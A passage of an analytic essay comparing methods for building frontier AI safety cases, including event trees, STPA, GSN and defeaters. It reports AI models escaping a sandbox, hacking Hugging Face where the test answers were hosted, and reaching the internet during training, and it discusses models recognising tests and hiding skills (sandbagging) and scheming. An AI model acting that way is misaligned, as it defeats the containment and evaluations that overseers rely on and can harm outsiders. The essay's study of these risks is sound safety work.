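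| Outcome | Calculation | Novices per year |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | 1,000 × 0.9 | 900 |
| The model answers, but the filter blocks it | 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 80 |
| The novice receives advice, but the attack fails | 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.95 | 19 |
| The attack succeeds | 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 | 1 |

The 80% figure has to measure the filter's performance on requests that have already got past the model. If the developer measured it on harmful requests in general, it is probably too high, because wording that gets past the model may also get past the filter. If the filter stops only 20% of these answers, four attacks succeed instead of one. The developer would also have to estimate how many of the successful novices would have succeeded using a search engine instead, since the claim is about the model's help.

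The branches at each split in the tree cover every possibility. For example, the filter either blocks an answer or it doesn't. The tree therefore covers everything that can follow a novice's request for help on the public service, but not the stolen-copy scenario, which starts from a different event.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) partly because accidents can happen even when every component works as intended. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Then they draw the system as a set of controllers, with the actions each can take and the feedback each receives. For every action, they consider four ways it could be unsafe:

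- The controller doesn't take the action when it is needed.
- The controller takes it when it is harmful.
- The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

Finally, they write loss scenarios to explain how each of these could happen. In the cyber example, one controller is the security team, which can suspend a user's account. It might act too late because the filter scores each message separately and the team's screen shows only daily totals, so twenty mildly suspicious messages from one account don't stand out. The novice then gets the whole plan even though the filter, the screen and the staff all worked as intended.

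None of these methods removes the completeness claim. A HAZOP team can work through every guide word and still miss a pipe that isn't on the drawing, and STPA covers only the controllers that the analysts drew. The developer now has to defend the claim that the description of the system includes everything that matters. This is progress, because a reviewer can compare the description with the real system, for example by walking round a chemical plant with the drawing. Nobody has a comparable drawing of how a large language model produces its behaviour, so these methods are likely to work better on the filters, accounts and staff around a model than on the model itself. Feakins and colleagues are similarly cautious, and expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on frontier AI.

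### From hazards to an argument

Feakins and colleagues show how a developer could turn a list of hazards into a safety argument. The developer identifies the hazardous events, eliminates those it can, and reduces the likelihood or severity of the rest. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The developer sets out the results in the safety argument.

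Feakins and colleagues sketch these steps for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model can help with such weapons because its training data contains relevant information, and there is too much data for the developer to remove all of that information. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model towards acceptable answers. This works imperfectly, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. Feakins and colleagues give sycophancy as an example of a risk that the owner might then accept, because training on human feedback can make a model more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. But sycophancy is a side effect of a safeguard, separate from the remaining weapons risk. A developer who follows this procedure therefore has to return to the list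 of hazards after adding each safeguard.

In the GSN diagram, the developer claims that each of the two hazardous events is "sufficiently controlled". The evidence on weapons includes filtered training data, the number of hours a red team needed to get past the safeguards, and a rule that only identified organisations may train the model further. For deceptive alignment (the model deceives its developers), the diagram gives two published definitions to choose from. The evidence includes measurements of how faithful the model's written reasoning is and how often the model detected that researchers were evaluating it.

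The diagram reasonably uses placeholders such as "X%" for results, but no value of X would show that a risk is sufficiently controlled until the developer has said how much control is sufficient. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, used deliberative alignment to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remainder. If a deployed model had a million opportunities to scheme, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 attempts, and the developer would need to know how much damage one attempt could do.

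The diagram's list of hazardous events ends in "etc", and Feakins and colleagues add a separate label for the completeness claim, "Confidence in completeness & relevance of hazardous behaviours". A reviewer can see that the argument needs this claim, but none of the evidence in the diagram bears on it, and Feakins and colleagues concede that it is currently unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify. The diagram also names its two events without developing them into scenarios. It doesn't describe how a CBRN-relevant answer would lead to deaths, so a reviewer cannot tell which step a given safeguard is supposed to interrupt. An event tree for each event would help with that.

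### The EU Code of Practice

European regulators have made scenarios part of the procedure they recommend for the most capable models, set out in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that developers may show compliance in other ways, and its *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to the *Overview*, the Commission's enforcement of the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

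Measure 2.2 in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an unofficial copy of the text, commits companies in one sentence to developing "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must also be appropriate. The risks always include CBRN weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and companies have to search for others themselves. The glossary defines a systemic risk scenario as one in which such a risk might materialise, so either a paragraph or a large event tree could qualify.

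The company must then build on its scenarios when it models the pathways to harm, and it must estimate the probability and severity of that harm, in words or in numbers. In its report to the EU's AI Office, it justifies in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and states the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The Code therefore requires something close to a safety case, built from scenarios. No measure requires the company to argue that its scenarios are complete, but two come close. One requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and the other requires a safety margin for the limitations of the company's own assessment.

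### *AI 2027*, a narrative with dates

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a well-known long narrative about AI. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds models that speed up its own research, and during 2027 the full automation of coding leads to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project compares the exercise to the American military's war games about Taiwan. It argues that writing out a complete scenario raises questions and connections its writers would otherwise have missed, and that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right.

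The writers don't claim that events will follow the story. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, told Lawfare that it was one of many possible futures, though the one that seemed most likely to the team, and that with unlimited time they would have portrayed a whole range. His co-author Eli Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through the details produces specific hypotheses, which are useful even when a particular one is improbable. Like a critic's scenario, a story with hundreds of details is almost certainly false as a whole, so its value has to lie in its parts.

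When the interviewer Jasmine Sun raised the criticism that *AI 2027* is "just sci-fi", Kokotajlo replied that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, while he was trying to predict what would happen. His intention gives a sceptic little reason to believe the result. Another co-author gives a better answer in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, pointing to the separate forecasts of computing power, timelines and AI goals behind the story. A reviewer would need to examine those forecasts, because the narrative itself mostly doesn't show the reasons for each step.

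Other critics dispute the predictions themselves. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a blogger calls them "way off" and offers competing ones, including that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027. The project had hoped for this kind of disagreement, in which both sides make predictions that can turn out to be wrong.

In February 2026 the team graded its own predictions for the previous year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimate that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the pace in the story, and they judge most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. Individual results varied:

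| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged and what they are compared with. Lifland and Kokotajlo average over categories of prediction. Across individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%, but nearly half of those predictions concern computing power, which they consider less informative. Growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was on pace compared with the team's model, but a third too slow compared with the graph they originally published, which contained an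 error. Some scores have since changed. In a reply to a review at Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario.

Self-grading deserves some suspicion, but the team published its figures in a spreadsheet, and its headline result of 65% is hardly flattering. The implications for the rest of the story are less clear. Lifland and Kokotajlo stretch the timetable to match the slower pace and, after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, move the rise to superintelligence from 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. That calculation corrects the story's speed but assumes its sequence of events. Accurate predictions about revenue and benchmarks in 2025 are weak evidence that automated coding would lead to superintelligence within a year or two.

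For a safety case, the most important question in such a scenario is whether the models share their developers' aims. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade this like a benchmark score, because the claim that a model is aligned stays untested until something goes badly wrong. The commenter hoped that research into models' internal workings might eventually provide a way to measure it. Until then, developers have to rely largely on staged tests, which a capable model may recognise.

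## Where do background assumptions sit in each form?

A safety case may rely on the background assumption that a model did not recognise a staged test. This assumption, like others, can fail without anyone noticing. A reviewer may check every claim and piece of evidence in the case and never come across an assumption that everyone involved took for granted.

### Four kinds of assumption

A reviewer who wants to find the assumptions behind a case can look for them under four headings:

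- The system: how the model and its safeguards behave. Buhl and colleagues mention the assumption that a safeguard resists jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its rules.
- The setting: who can use the model, through what service, and what else it can reach.
- The evidence: whether the tests measure what they appear to measure.
- The adversary: what an attacker wants, knows and can afford.

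The most common assumption about evidence is probably that the evaluators brought out the model's full ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' published policies, lists an intention to test models in ways that do not underestimate their abilities. A developer can intend this and still fail, so its safety case needs either evidence that the tests succeeded or an assumption that they did.

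The headings overlap when the model itself might be the adversary. Someone who expects a model to attempt a test only by the permitted means assumes something about the system and also assumes there is no adversary.

### Assumptions in an explicit argument

In GSN, the author can record background assumptions in three kinds of box. A context box defines a term, such as "novice", or fixes where the argument applies. An assumption box holds an unsupported premise, such as the one about how hard paid volunteers try. A justification box gives the reason for a choice, such as "we compare the model with web search because novices already have it". Each box applies to the goal or strategy beside it and to everything underneath.

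Reviewers have to ask different questions about assumptions and definitions, because an assumption can be false, whereas a definition can only be unsuitable. Buhl and colleagues base their idea of scope on an earlier definition of context but also include assumptions in the scope, which blurs the difference. If a safeguard turned out to be easy to jailbreak, its developer could then reply that the safety case was never wrong and had merely stopped applying. Buhl and colleagues partly guard against this by asking reviewers to judge whether the assumptions are reasonable.

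A reviewer can challenge a written assumption without disputing the rest of the case. In November 2026 Apollo Research agreed to assess four claims about OpenAI's models. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one claim is that the models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and another is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can know only about the attempts it detects, so a clean record is good evidence for the first claim only if the second is true. If detection had remained a background assumption, the clean record would have looked like stronger evidence than it is.

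The author can also attach an expiry condition to a written assumption. For example, the author needs to review the choice of web search as the comparison once search engines include answers from a model of similar ability.

The main weakness of this approach is that people can record only the assumptions they have noticed, and the ones a whole team shares are the hardest to notice. Those who worked on the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, widely believed that a plane with decades of service was safe anyway. A tidy row of assumption boxes may even make readers think there are no other assumptions. Authors can also misuse the boxes by labeling a premise that is hard to support as an assumption, since assumptions, unlike goals, don't need evidence.

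Outsiders can help find assumptions that nobody noticed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its outside assessors could find failures "we may not have anticipated". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that interviews with employees help assessors find their blind spots. She complains that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal messages.

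### Assumptions in a story

The author of a scenario rarely lists its assumptions. Most of them are in the opening situation and in what the characters want and know. Here is the cyber claim as a plain story:

> A man with no technical training, angry with his former employer, asks the chat service how to break into the company's network. The model gives him the kind of general advice found in textbooks. He cannot apply it and gives up by the end of the evening.

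The claim that the model gives novices no significant help depends on at least six assumptions. A reader could find only some of them in the story.

| Assumption | Kind | Could a reader find it in the story? |
|---|---|---|
| The model on the service behaves like the version that the developer tested | System | No. The story mentions only "the model". |
| People can reach the model only through the developer's chat service | Setting | Partly. The man uses the service, but the reader doesn't learn whether he had another way. |
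| The evaluators brought out the model's full ability | Evidence | No. The textbook advice appears as a plain fact about the model. |
| Paid volunteers try as hard as people with a real motive | Evidence | No. There is no trial in the story. |
| A novice works without help from anyone more skilled | Adversary | Yes. The man is alone. |
| A novice does not persist much longer than the trial allowed | Adversary | Yes. He gives up after an evening. |

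The story is most useful for assumptions about the attacker, because he is the main character, and least useful for assumptions about evidence, because the tests took place before the story begins. A reader may also see a detail without realising that the conclusion depends on it. For example, the man's decision to give up after an evening looks like characterisation. One way to find out is to change the detail and see whether the ending changes. If he had three weeks and a friend who works in security, he might well get into the network, and the developer would then have to say why the claim ignores such people.

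The story also contains an assumption that isn't in the table. The man asks openly for help with a break-in, so readers wouldn't wonder what happens if he disguises his purpose. A developer could make this assumption by accident, since an open request is the easiest kind to imagine.

A story about the testing itself would bring out the assumptions about evidence that the story of the angry man leaves out. In it, a volunteer paid by the hour gets bored and stops after ten minutes, and an evaluator who is short of time uses the first prompt that comes to mind. The model scores badly and the developer releases it. Few people write scenarios about their own testing, although doing so would take little effort.

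### The sandbox that did not hold

In July 2026, an assumption about the setting failed at OpenAI. The company was testing how well some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them from affecting other systems. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks for the test. The models got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face also hosted the answers to the test, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

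OpenAI's staff almost certainly knew they were depending on the sandbox's isolation, since isolation is the purpose of a sandbox, but they probably overestimated its strength. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the incident made the company realise its safety assumptions were not strong enough. Because the models' refusals were reduced in this test, the safety of outsiders depended more than usual on isolation. Naming both safeguards in an argument would have made this easy to see.

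Suppose someone had described the test beforehand as a scenario: "A model in a sealed environment works through a set of hacking exercises, and the researchers record its score." A reader would accept the sealed environment as the setting and assume that the model wants to solve the exercises. In the actual test, according to Common Dreams, the models treated every obstacle to a higher score as a problem to solve. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling them "rogue" because they were doing a task that OpenAI had set them. She added that very few people understand the limitations of sandboxing. Her objection concerns the models' motive, but the sandbox had to contain them whatever their motive was.

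A scenario that began with a model getting onto the internet would have called both assumptions into question. It would have been easy to imagine, since people have written stories about escaping machines for decades. But a story can't show how strong a particular sandbox is, and somebody has to test that by trying to break out of it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. It also isolates their work in virtual machines, cuts the entire computing cluster off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape. Outside the training environment, it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

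OpenAI still relies heavily on security and sandboxing during training because it cannot yet fully rely on the models' alignment. Alignment and other controls become more important only when models gain wider access in deployment. The larger change is that OpenAI now plans for a barrier to fail and expects another layer of protection to prevent or limit the harm.

That plan itself assumes that the layers will not fail together. An incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had already tightened its security, is some evidence against this, because assumptions about both isolation and the response to an alert failed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, a model in training got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot. The monitoring worked, and a human reviewer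 acknowledged the alert within three minutes. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not, and someone stopped it by hand more than two hours later.

OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to a Chinese summary of the November post, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, without depending on each research job to shut itself down. The 35 seconds do not include the time staff need to decide to give the instruction. A Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This should remove the wait for a staff decision, as long as monitoring detects the breach.

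### Expiry conditions and triggers

The automatic stop is a strict kind of trigger. OpenAI assumes that the model has no internet access, watches for signs that this is false, and has decided in advance what to do if it finds one. Most assumptions go out of date less abruptly, so a developer needs other ways to track them.

One place for background assumptions is the scope, where the developer already allows for some improvement in the model. Buhl and colleagues propose that the scope also specify whether opening the model to more users requires an updated case. The scope can also set a fixed lifetime for the case, such as two years. A date is easy to enforce, but it is a guess about how quickly things will change. For frontier AI, two years would probably be too long.

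Buhl and colleagues therefore also suggest updates in response to events, such as a new jailbreak or a significant improvement to a model after its release. They suggest that developers track measurements that bear on particular claims. For example, if a safety case estimates how often a model refuses harmful requests, the developer should compare that estimate with the rate in actual use. A judgement about a model's abilities can also be a trigger. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI decided on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and then extended a monitoring requirement to all of Astra's tool use.

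For the assumption that failed in July, an entry with expiry conditions might have looked like this:

> Assumption: the test environment has no usable route to the internet. This needs review if anyone changes the network, if a model reaches an outside address, or before testing a model that is better at cyberattacks than the last one that tried to get out.

The last condition is the easiest to forget. An improvement in the model can invalidate an assumption about the setting even when the setting hasn't changed. A developer who reviewed the sandbox only after changes to the network would have missed this.

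A "dynamic safety case" is one that safety engineers keep updating from operating data. Each important claim or assumption has an indicator, and when a reading leaves the expected range, the engineers review the parts of the argument that depend on that claim or assumption. Feakins and colleagues regard safety cases in general as dynamic documents, and note that engineers were already complaining about safety case "shelf-ware" in 2008. Indicators work well for refusal rates and network traffic. It is harder to find one for the assumption that evaluators brought out a model's full ability, since the sign that they did not may be a better prompting method published a year later, and indicators can't help with assumptions that nobody identified.

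### Cases that begin at release

Feakins and colleagues criticise the habit of writing AI safety cases shortly before release, which leaves another blind spot. Clymer and colleagues, for example, write about a "deployment window" and focus on deployment decisions, though they say developers could adapt their framework to training. Feakins and colleagues find this insufficient. They compare it with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and the fact that it didn't crash in tests is only part of the argument.

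The July incident supports them, since the models that caused the harm were still in testing. In Transformer, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares it to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't even passengers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* barred the company from deploying a model with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, but required safeguards during development only when a model reached the next level, "Critical". This rule is reasonable only if models below the Critical level can do little harm to outsiders before release.

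By late September OpenAI had moved towards the York position. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". But the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. Feakins and colleagues would probably object to this gap too. They criticise an earlier proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because they consider the stages of model development too closely connected to assess one at a time.

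OpenAI's November account comes closer to what they want, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and from there to the public. A developer can most easily lose track of an assumption when a model moves between stages. During training, OpenAI tries to keep the model off the live internet. In internal deployment, as IT之家 notes, employees can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's messages and code. The assumption that the model is off the internet, which OpenAI worked hard to make true during training, is then false by design, and any conclusion that depended on it needs new support. A reviewer could trace those conclusions if a single case covered the model's whole life, but if each stage has a separate document, somebody has to remember that the earlier one relied on the assumption.

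## How does each form deal with reasons for doubt?

A reviewer who learns that a model now has internet access has a reason to doubt every conclusion that depended on its isolation. The philosopher John Pollock studied such reasons, which he called defeaters. On his definition, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) quote in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, a defeater is information that can force someone to withdraw a conclusion they reached by a defeasible argument. An argument is defeasible if its premises give good support to the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Goodenough and colleagues, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, write such an argument as

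if E, then (usually) C, unless R, S, T, …

where E is the evidence, C is the claim and the letters after "unless" are defeaters. The dots are there because nobody can finish the list.

### Three kinds of defeater

Pollock distinguished defeaters that attack a conclusion from defeaters that attack the inference leading to it. Goodenough and colleagues add a third kind, taken from Henry Prakken's work on argumentation, that attacks the premises.

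| Defeater | What it attacks | Example against the cyber claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | A novice used the model to break into a company's network and could not have done it with a search engine. |
| Undermining | The evidence | The evaluators tested an earlier version of the model. |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | The model recognised the exercises as tests, so its low score may not reflect its ability. |

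If enough novices break into networks this way, the claim that the model gives them no significant help is false. If the evaluators tested the wrong version, their result is useless, but the claim may still be true. The claim may also be true if the model recognised the test. In that case the evaluators tested the right version and recorded the score accurately, but nobody can safely infer the model's abilities from it.

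How a doubt is labelled depends partly on how the evidence is worded. If the developer records the evidence as "a score of 12%", the doubt about recognition applies to the next step of the argument, but if the developer records it as "a measurement of the model's full ability", the same doubt applies to the evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues use only two kinds of doubt, rebutting and undercutting, in their 2021 templates for autonomous systems. Knowing exactly which part of the case a doubt affects is more useful than classifying the doubt.

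### Removing doubts one at a time

In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed establishing a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. Goodenough and colleagues applied this idea to safety cases, creating a method that engineers now usually call eliminative argumentation. In this method, a successful test adds confidence only if it removes a particular reason for doubt.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, apply the method to the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous, and the argument proceeds in four steps:

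1. Ask what would show that the claim is false. Experts might find an ambiguous marking, or the logs might contain mistakes by users who misread a key.
2. Find evidence against each possibility. Here, a review found no ambiguities and the logs contain no such mistakes.
3. Look for doubts about this evidence and about what it supports. The experts may have reviewed an old design, or reviewed it badly. The logs may be inaccurate, the trials may have been too few, and the users or the conditions may have been untypical.
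4. Remove these doubts where possible, and stop when further doubts would no longer be credible.

Step 3 produces six specific doubts. In the example, Goodenough and colleagues treat four as removed and write the result as 4|6, which they read as "four out of six". This isn't a fraction and doesn't mean the claim is 67% likely to be true. The two remaining doubts concern untypical users and untypical conditions. Both could also remain in the cyber trial, where paid volunteers attempt artificial exercises.

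Sometimes the evidence confirms a doubt. If a device turns out to fail in freezing weather, its maker has to fix it or narrow the claim to temperatures above freezing.

The count depends on how the author divides up the doubts, which is an obvious objection to it. Goodenough and colleagues show this themselves with a small program that has four blocks of code and two routes through them. A single test successfully runs three of the blocks along one route. The same test removes three out of four doubts if the author lists one per block, but one out of two if the author lists one per route.

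An author can also inflate the count by adding trivial doubts that are easy to refute. Ten of them would turn four out of six into fourteen out of sixteen. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard record for each doubt, warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. The count also gives likely and remote doubts the same weight, a problem Goodenough and colleagues acknowledged and left for later work. And once 15,000 successful tests have removed a doubt, another 15,000 don't change the count, although most engineers would find them reassuring.

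Goodenough and colleagues reply that readers should look at the doubts that remain instead of comparing the counts of different arguments. In the program, one doubt remains under either division, because some code has never run. As for doubts that nobody listed, they point out that every safety case is open to revision when new information arrives, and that their method only makes this explicit.

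This is a good reason to list doubts, but it does little to justify counting them. A reviewer also needs to know how the author looked for doubts, because a short list of remaining ones may result from either thorough work or a lazy search.

### Doubts inside the argument

Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in 2020, keeps an ordinary argument for safety and adds the doubts to it. Under the rules in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), anyone working on the case can attach a doubt to any part of the argument diagram, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Someone then has to investigate the doubt, and may dismiss it as unfounded or refine it into a specific defeater with its own argument beneath it.

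Each claim in the diagram counts as true, false or unsupported. An open doubt makes the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. Suppose a reviewer of the cyber case attaches the doubt "the model recognised the exercises" to the step from a low score to a lack of skill. The claim at the top becomes unsupported, even though the reviewer has not yet produced any evidence. The developer cannot call the case finished until somebody has dealt with the doubt.

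If the developer refutes a doubt, it has no further effect, but it can stay in the file as a comment for later readers with the same worry. If the doubt is right, the developer has to change the argument and perhaps the system. The developer may also accept a doubt as residual, with a written justification that the risk is tolerable given its likelihood and consequences.

One way to refute a defeater is to attach another defeater to it. In the cyber case, the developer could answer that scores stayed low after further training on examples of successful attacks, which should have brought out any hidden skill. A reviewer might object in turn that an attacker could have better examples. Bloomfield and colleagues accept such chains only if each new defeater introduces a different concern. Otherwise one side could keep repeating forever that the model is capable, and the other that it is not.

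A successful defeater normally makes a claim unsupported rather than false. The developer's rule might be "if the exercises are realistic and the scores are low, the model gives novices no significant help". If the exercises turn out to be unrealistic, it doesn't follow that the model does give significant help. Concluding that it does would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which means inferring "not B" from "if A, then B" and "not A". The exception is what Bloomfield and colleagues call an exact defeater, whose claim directly negates the claim it attacks. Refuting an exact defeater establishes the original claim, so authors who prefer eliminative argumentation can use that method within an Assurance 2.0 case.

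Defeaters can also expose a gap in a completeness claim. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who argues that a new light is in order because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are. A doubter objects that this is not enough, since any of the parts could fail next week. The electrician did not say whether "in order" meant working today or working for years. The revised argument has to define the term and cover the future as well as the present. In the cyber case, a similar doubt about "no significant help" might reveal that nobody had decided whether the claim covers next year's prompting methods.

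Reviewers can go beyond single doubts and try to build a counter-case, a full argument for the opposite conclusion. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* describes counter-cases as one way Assurance 2.0 reduces bias. In the cyber example, the reviewer would argue that novices do get significant help and look for evidence of it. If someone published this counter-case to be weighed against the developer's case, it would be a risk case. Even a failed attempt is useful, because it shows what evidence the opposite conclusion lacks.

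There will probably be more doubts about a frontier model than a team has time to investigate. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking them by four factors: how much a doubt would lower confidence in the top claim, how badly it would damage the logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. A drawback is that a team in a hurry has a reason to put off damaging doubts that take a lot of work to resolve, such as "The model recognised the test".

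People disagree about whether the document that reviewers receive should include the doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues quote a colleague who holds that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", and their software can hide the defeaters or show them. Hiding them keeps a large case readable, and some people also want reviewers to judge the finished argument independently of its developers. For frontier AI, it seems better to show at least the serious doubts that the developer dismissed. Outside reviewers often cannot repeat the developer's tests, so the reasons for a dismissal may be the only part of it they can check.

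### Doubts about a story

Readers who doubt a scenario usually respond with another story or add an event. In one scenario, for example, an angry former employee asks the model for help, gets textbook advice and gives up by the end of the evening. A critic adds that the employee finds a forum where people share prompts that get past the model's refusals. The developer adds that the security team notices the pattern and suspends his account. The critic then has him open a second account with a friend's phone number. Eventually one side dismisses the other's latest event as implausible.

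Such an exchange can be productive. Perhaps nobody had considered that a suspended user can come back, and the developer can now check how easy that is. But the two sides have no agreed rule for stopping. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to write down why a residual doubt is tolerable. A scenario writer can give reasons for dismissing an event, but the form doesn't require any, and the single word "unlikely" is enough.

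Rebutting defeaters fit easily into a story. To rebut the cyber claim, a critic can describe a novice who succeeds with the model's help. Undermining defeaters are harder to fit in because they concern tests run before the story begins. The critic has to tell a separate story, about the evaluators, in which someone loads the wrong version of the model.

Undercutting defeaters are the hardest to express in a story. The critic can again tell a story about the evaluators, in which the model notices that the target is artificial and deliberately fails. But this story ends like the developer's, with a low score and no harm to anyone. The doubt is that two quite different models could have produced the score. It concerns the relation between the evidence and the claim, which no single event in either story shows.

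To make the doubt look serious, the critic will probably extend the scenario so that the same model gives a novice expert help after its release. But this turns an undercutting defeater into a rebutting one, which is a much stronger claim. The critic must now argue that the model would recognise the test, hide a dangerous skill and later share it with someone able to use it. The developer may be right that this whole sequence is unlikely, but that doesn't remove the original doubt about the score.

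A calculation based on how Assurance 2.0 weighs evidence shows the difference. Suppose that an unskilled model always gets a low score. A skilled model that doesn't recognise the test gets a low score 5% of the time, perhaps because of poor prompting, and a skilled model that does recognise it always hides its skill and gets a low score. These numbers are invented. The last column of the table divides the chance of a low score from an unskilled model by the chance of one from a skilled model.

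| Chance that a skilled model recognises the test | Chance that a skilled model gets a low score | Strength of a low score as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20 |
| 10% | 14.5% | about 7 |
| 50% | 52.5% | about 2 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 (no evidence either way) |

A 10% chance of recognition removes about two thirds of the evidence's strength. A reader who heard the critic's story, including what happens afterward, might put its probability well below 10% and dismiss it without noticing that the developer's main evidence had become much weaker. In an explicit argument, the reviewer can attach the doubt to the inference from score to skill without having to predict any harm.

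Someone writing scenarios can address the problem by drawing an event tree of the test, with a branch for whether the model recognises the test. This would be worth doing, but the writer would still have to compare the trees for a skilled and an unskilled model and explain what the comparison implies about the score, which requires writing an argument.

### Authors who want the answer to be "safe"

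All these methods depend on someone looking for doubts. The people who know a system best usually write its safety case, and they usually hope to conclude that it is safe. This makes them prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to judge it more favourably. As an example of the harm this bias can cause, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024), in *CoDefeater*, cite the Nimrod aircraft that crashed in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, after its safety case had missed the danger.

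Scenarios are open to the same bias. An author who believes the model is harmless will tend to imagine an unskilled attacker who gives up quickly.

One remedy is to have the engineer preparing the case record every doubt and argue that the system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias helps her find faults. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for cars and other products, describes adopting this method, called eliminative argumentation, in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*. The idea is sensible, but this is the company's account of its own practice. The engineer also still works for the company and chooses which doubts to record, so she may record only those she knows how to answer.

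Other people can raise doubts that the author would not. Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops to find defeaters while developing their templates for autonomous systems. Barrett and colleagues think that AI developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems, and they recommend "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company. Unlike an ordinary red team, which attacks the model, these reviewers would explicitly aim to find flaws in the safety case's reasoning, for example by asking why anyone should believe that a low score reflects a lack of skill. METR has already reviewed some of Anthropic's reports in roughly this way.

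Independent challengers see only what the developer lets them see, and they may report trivial flaws because their job is to find flaws. The developer can also ignore them. *Defeater Cards* partly addresses this last problem by asking anyone who dismisses a doubt to write down their reason, the assumptions behind it, and the damage the doubt could do. If one of those assumptions later fails, reviewers know which dismissals to reconsider.

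### Doubts from a language model

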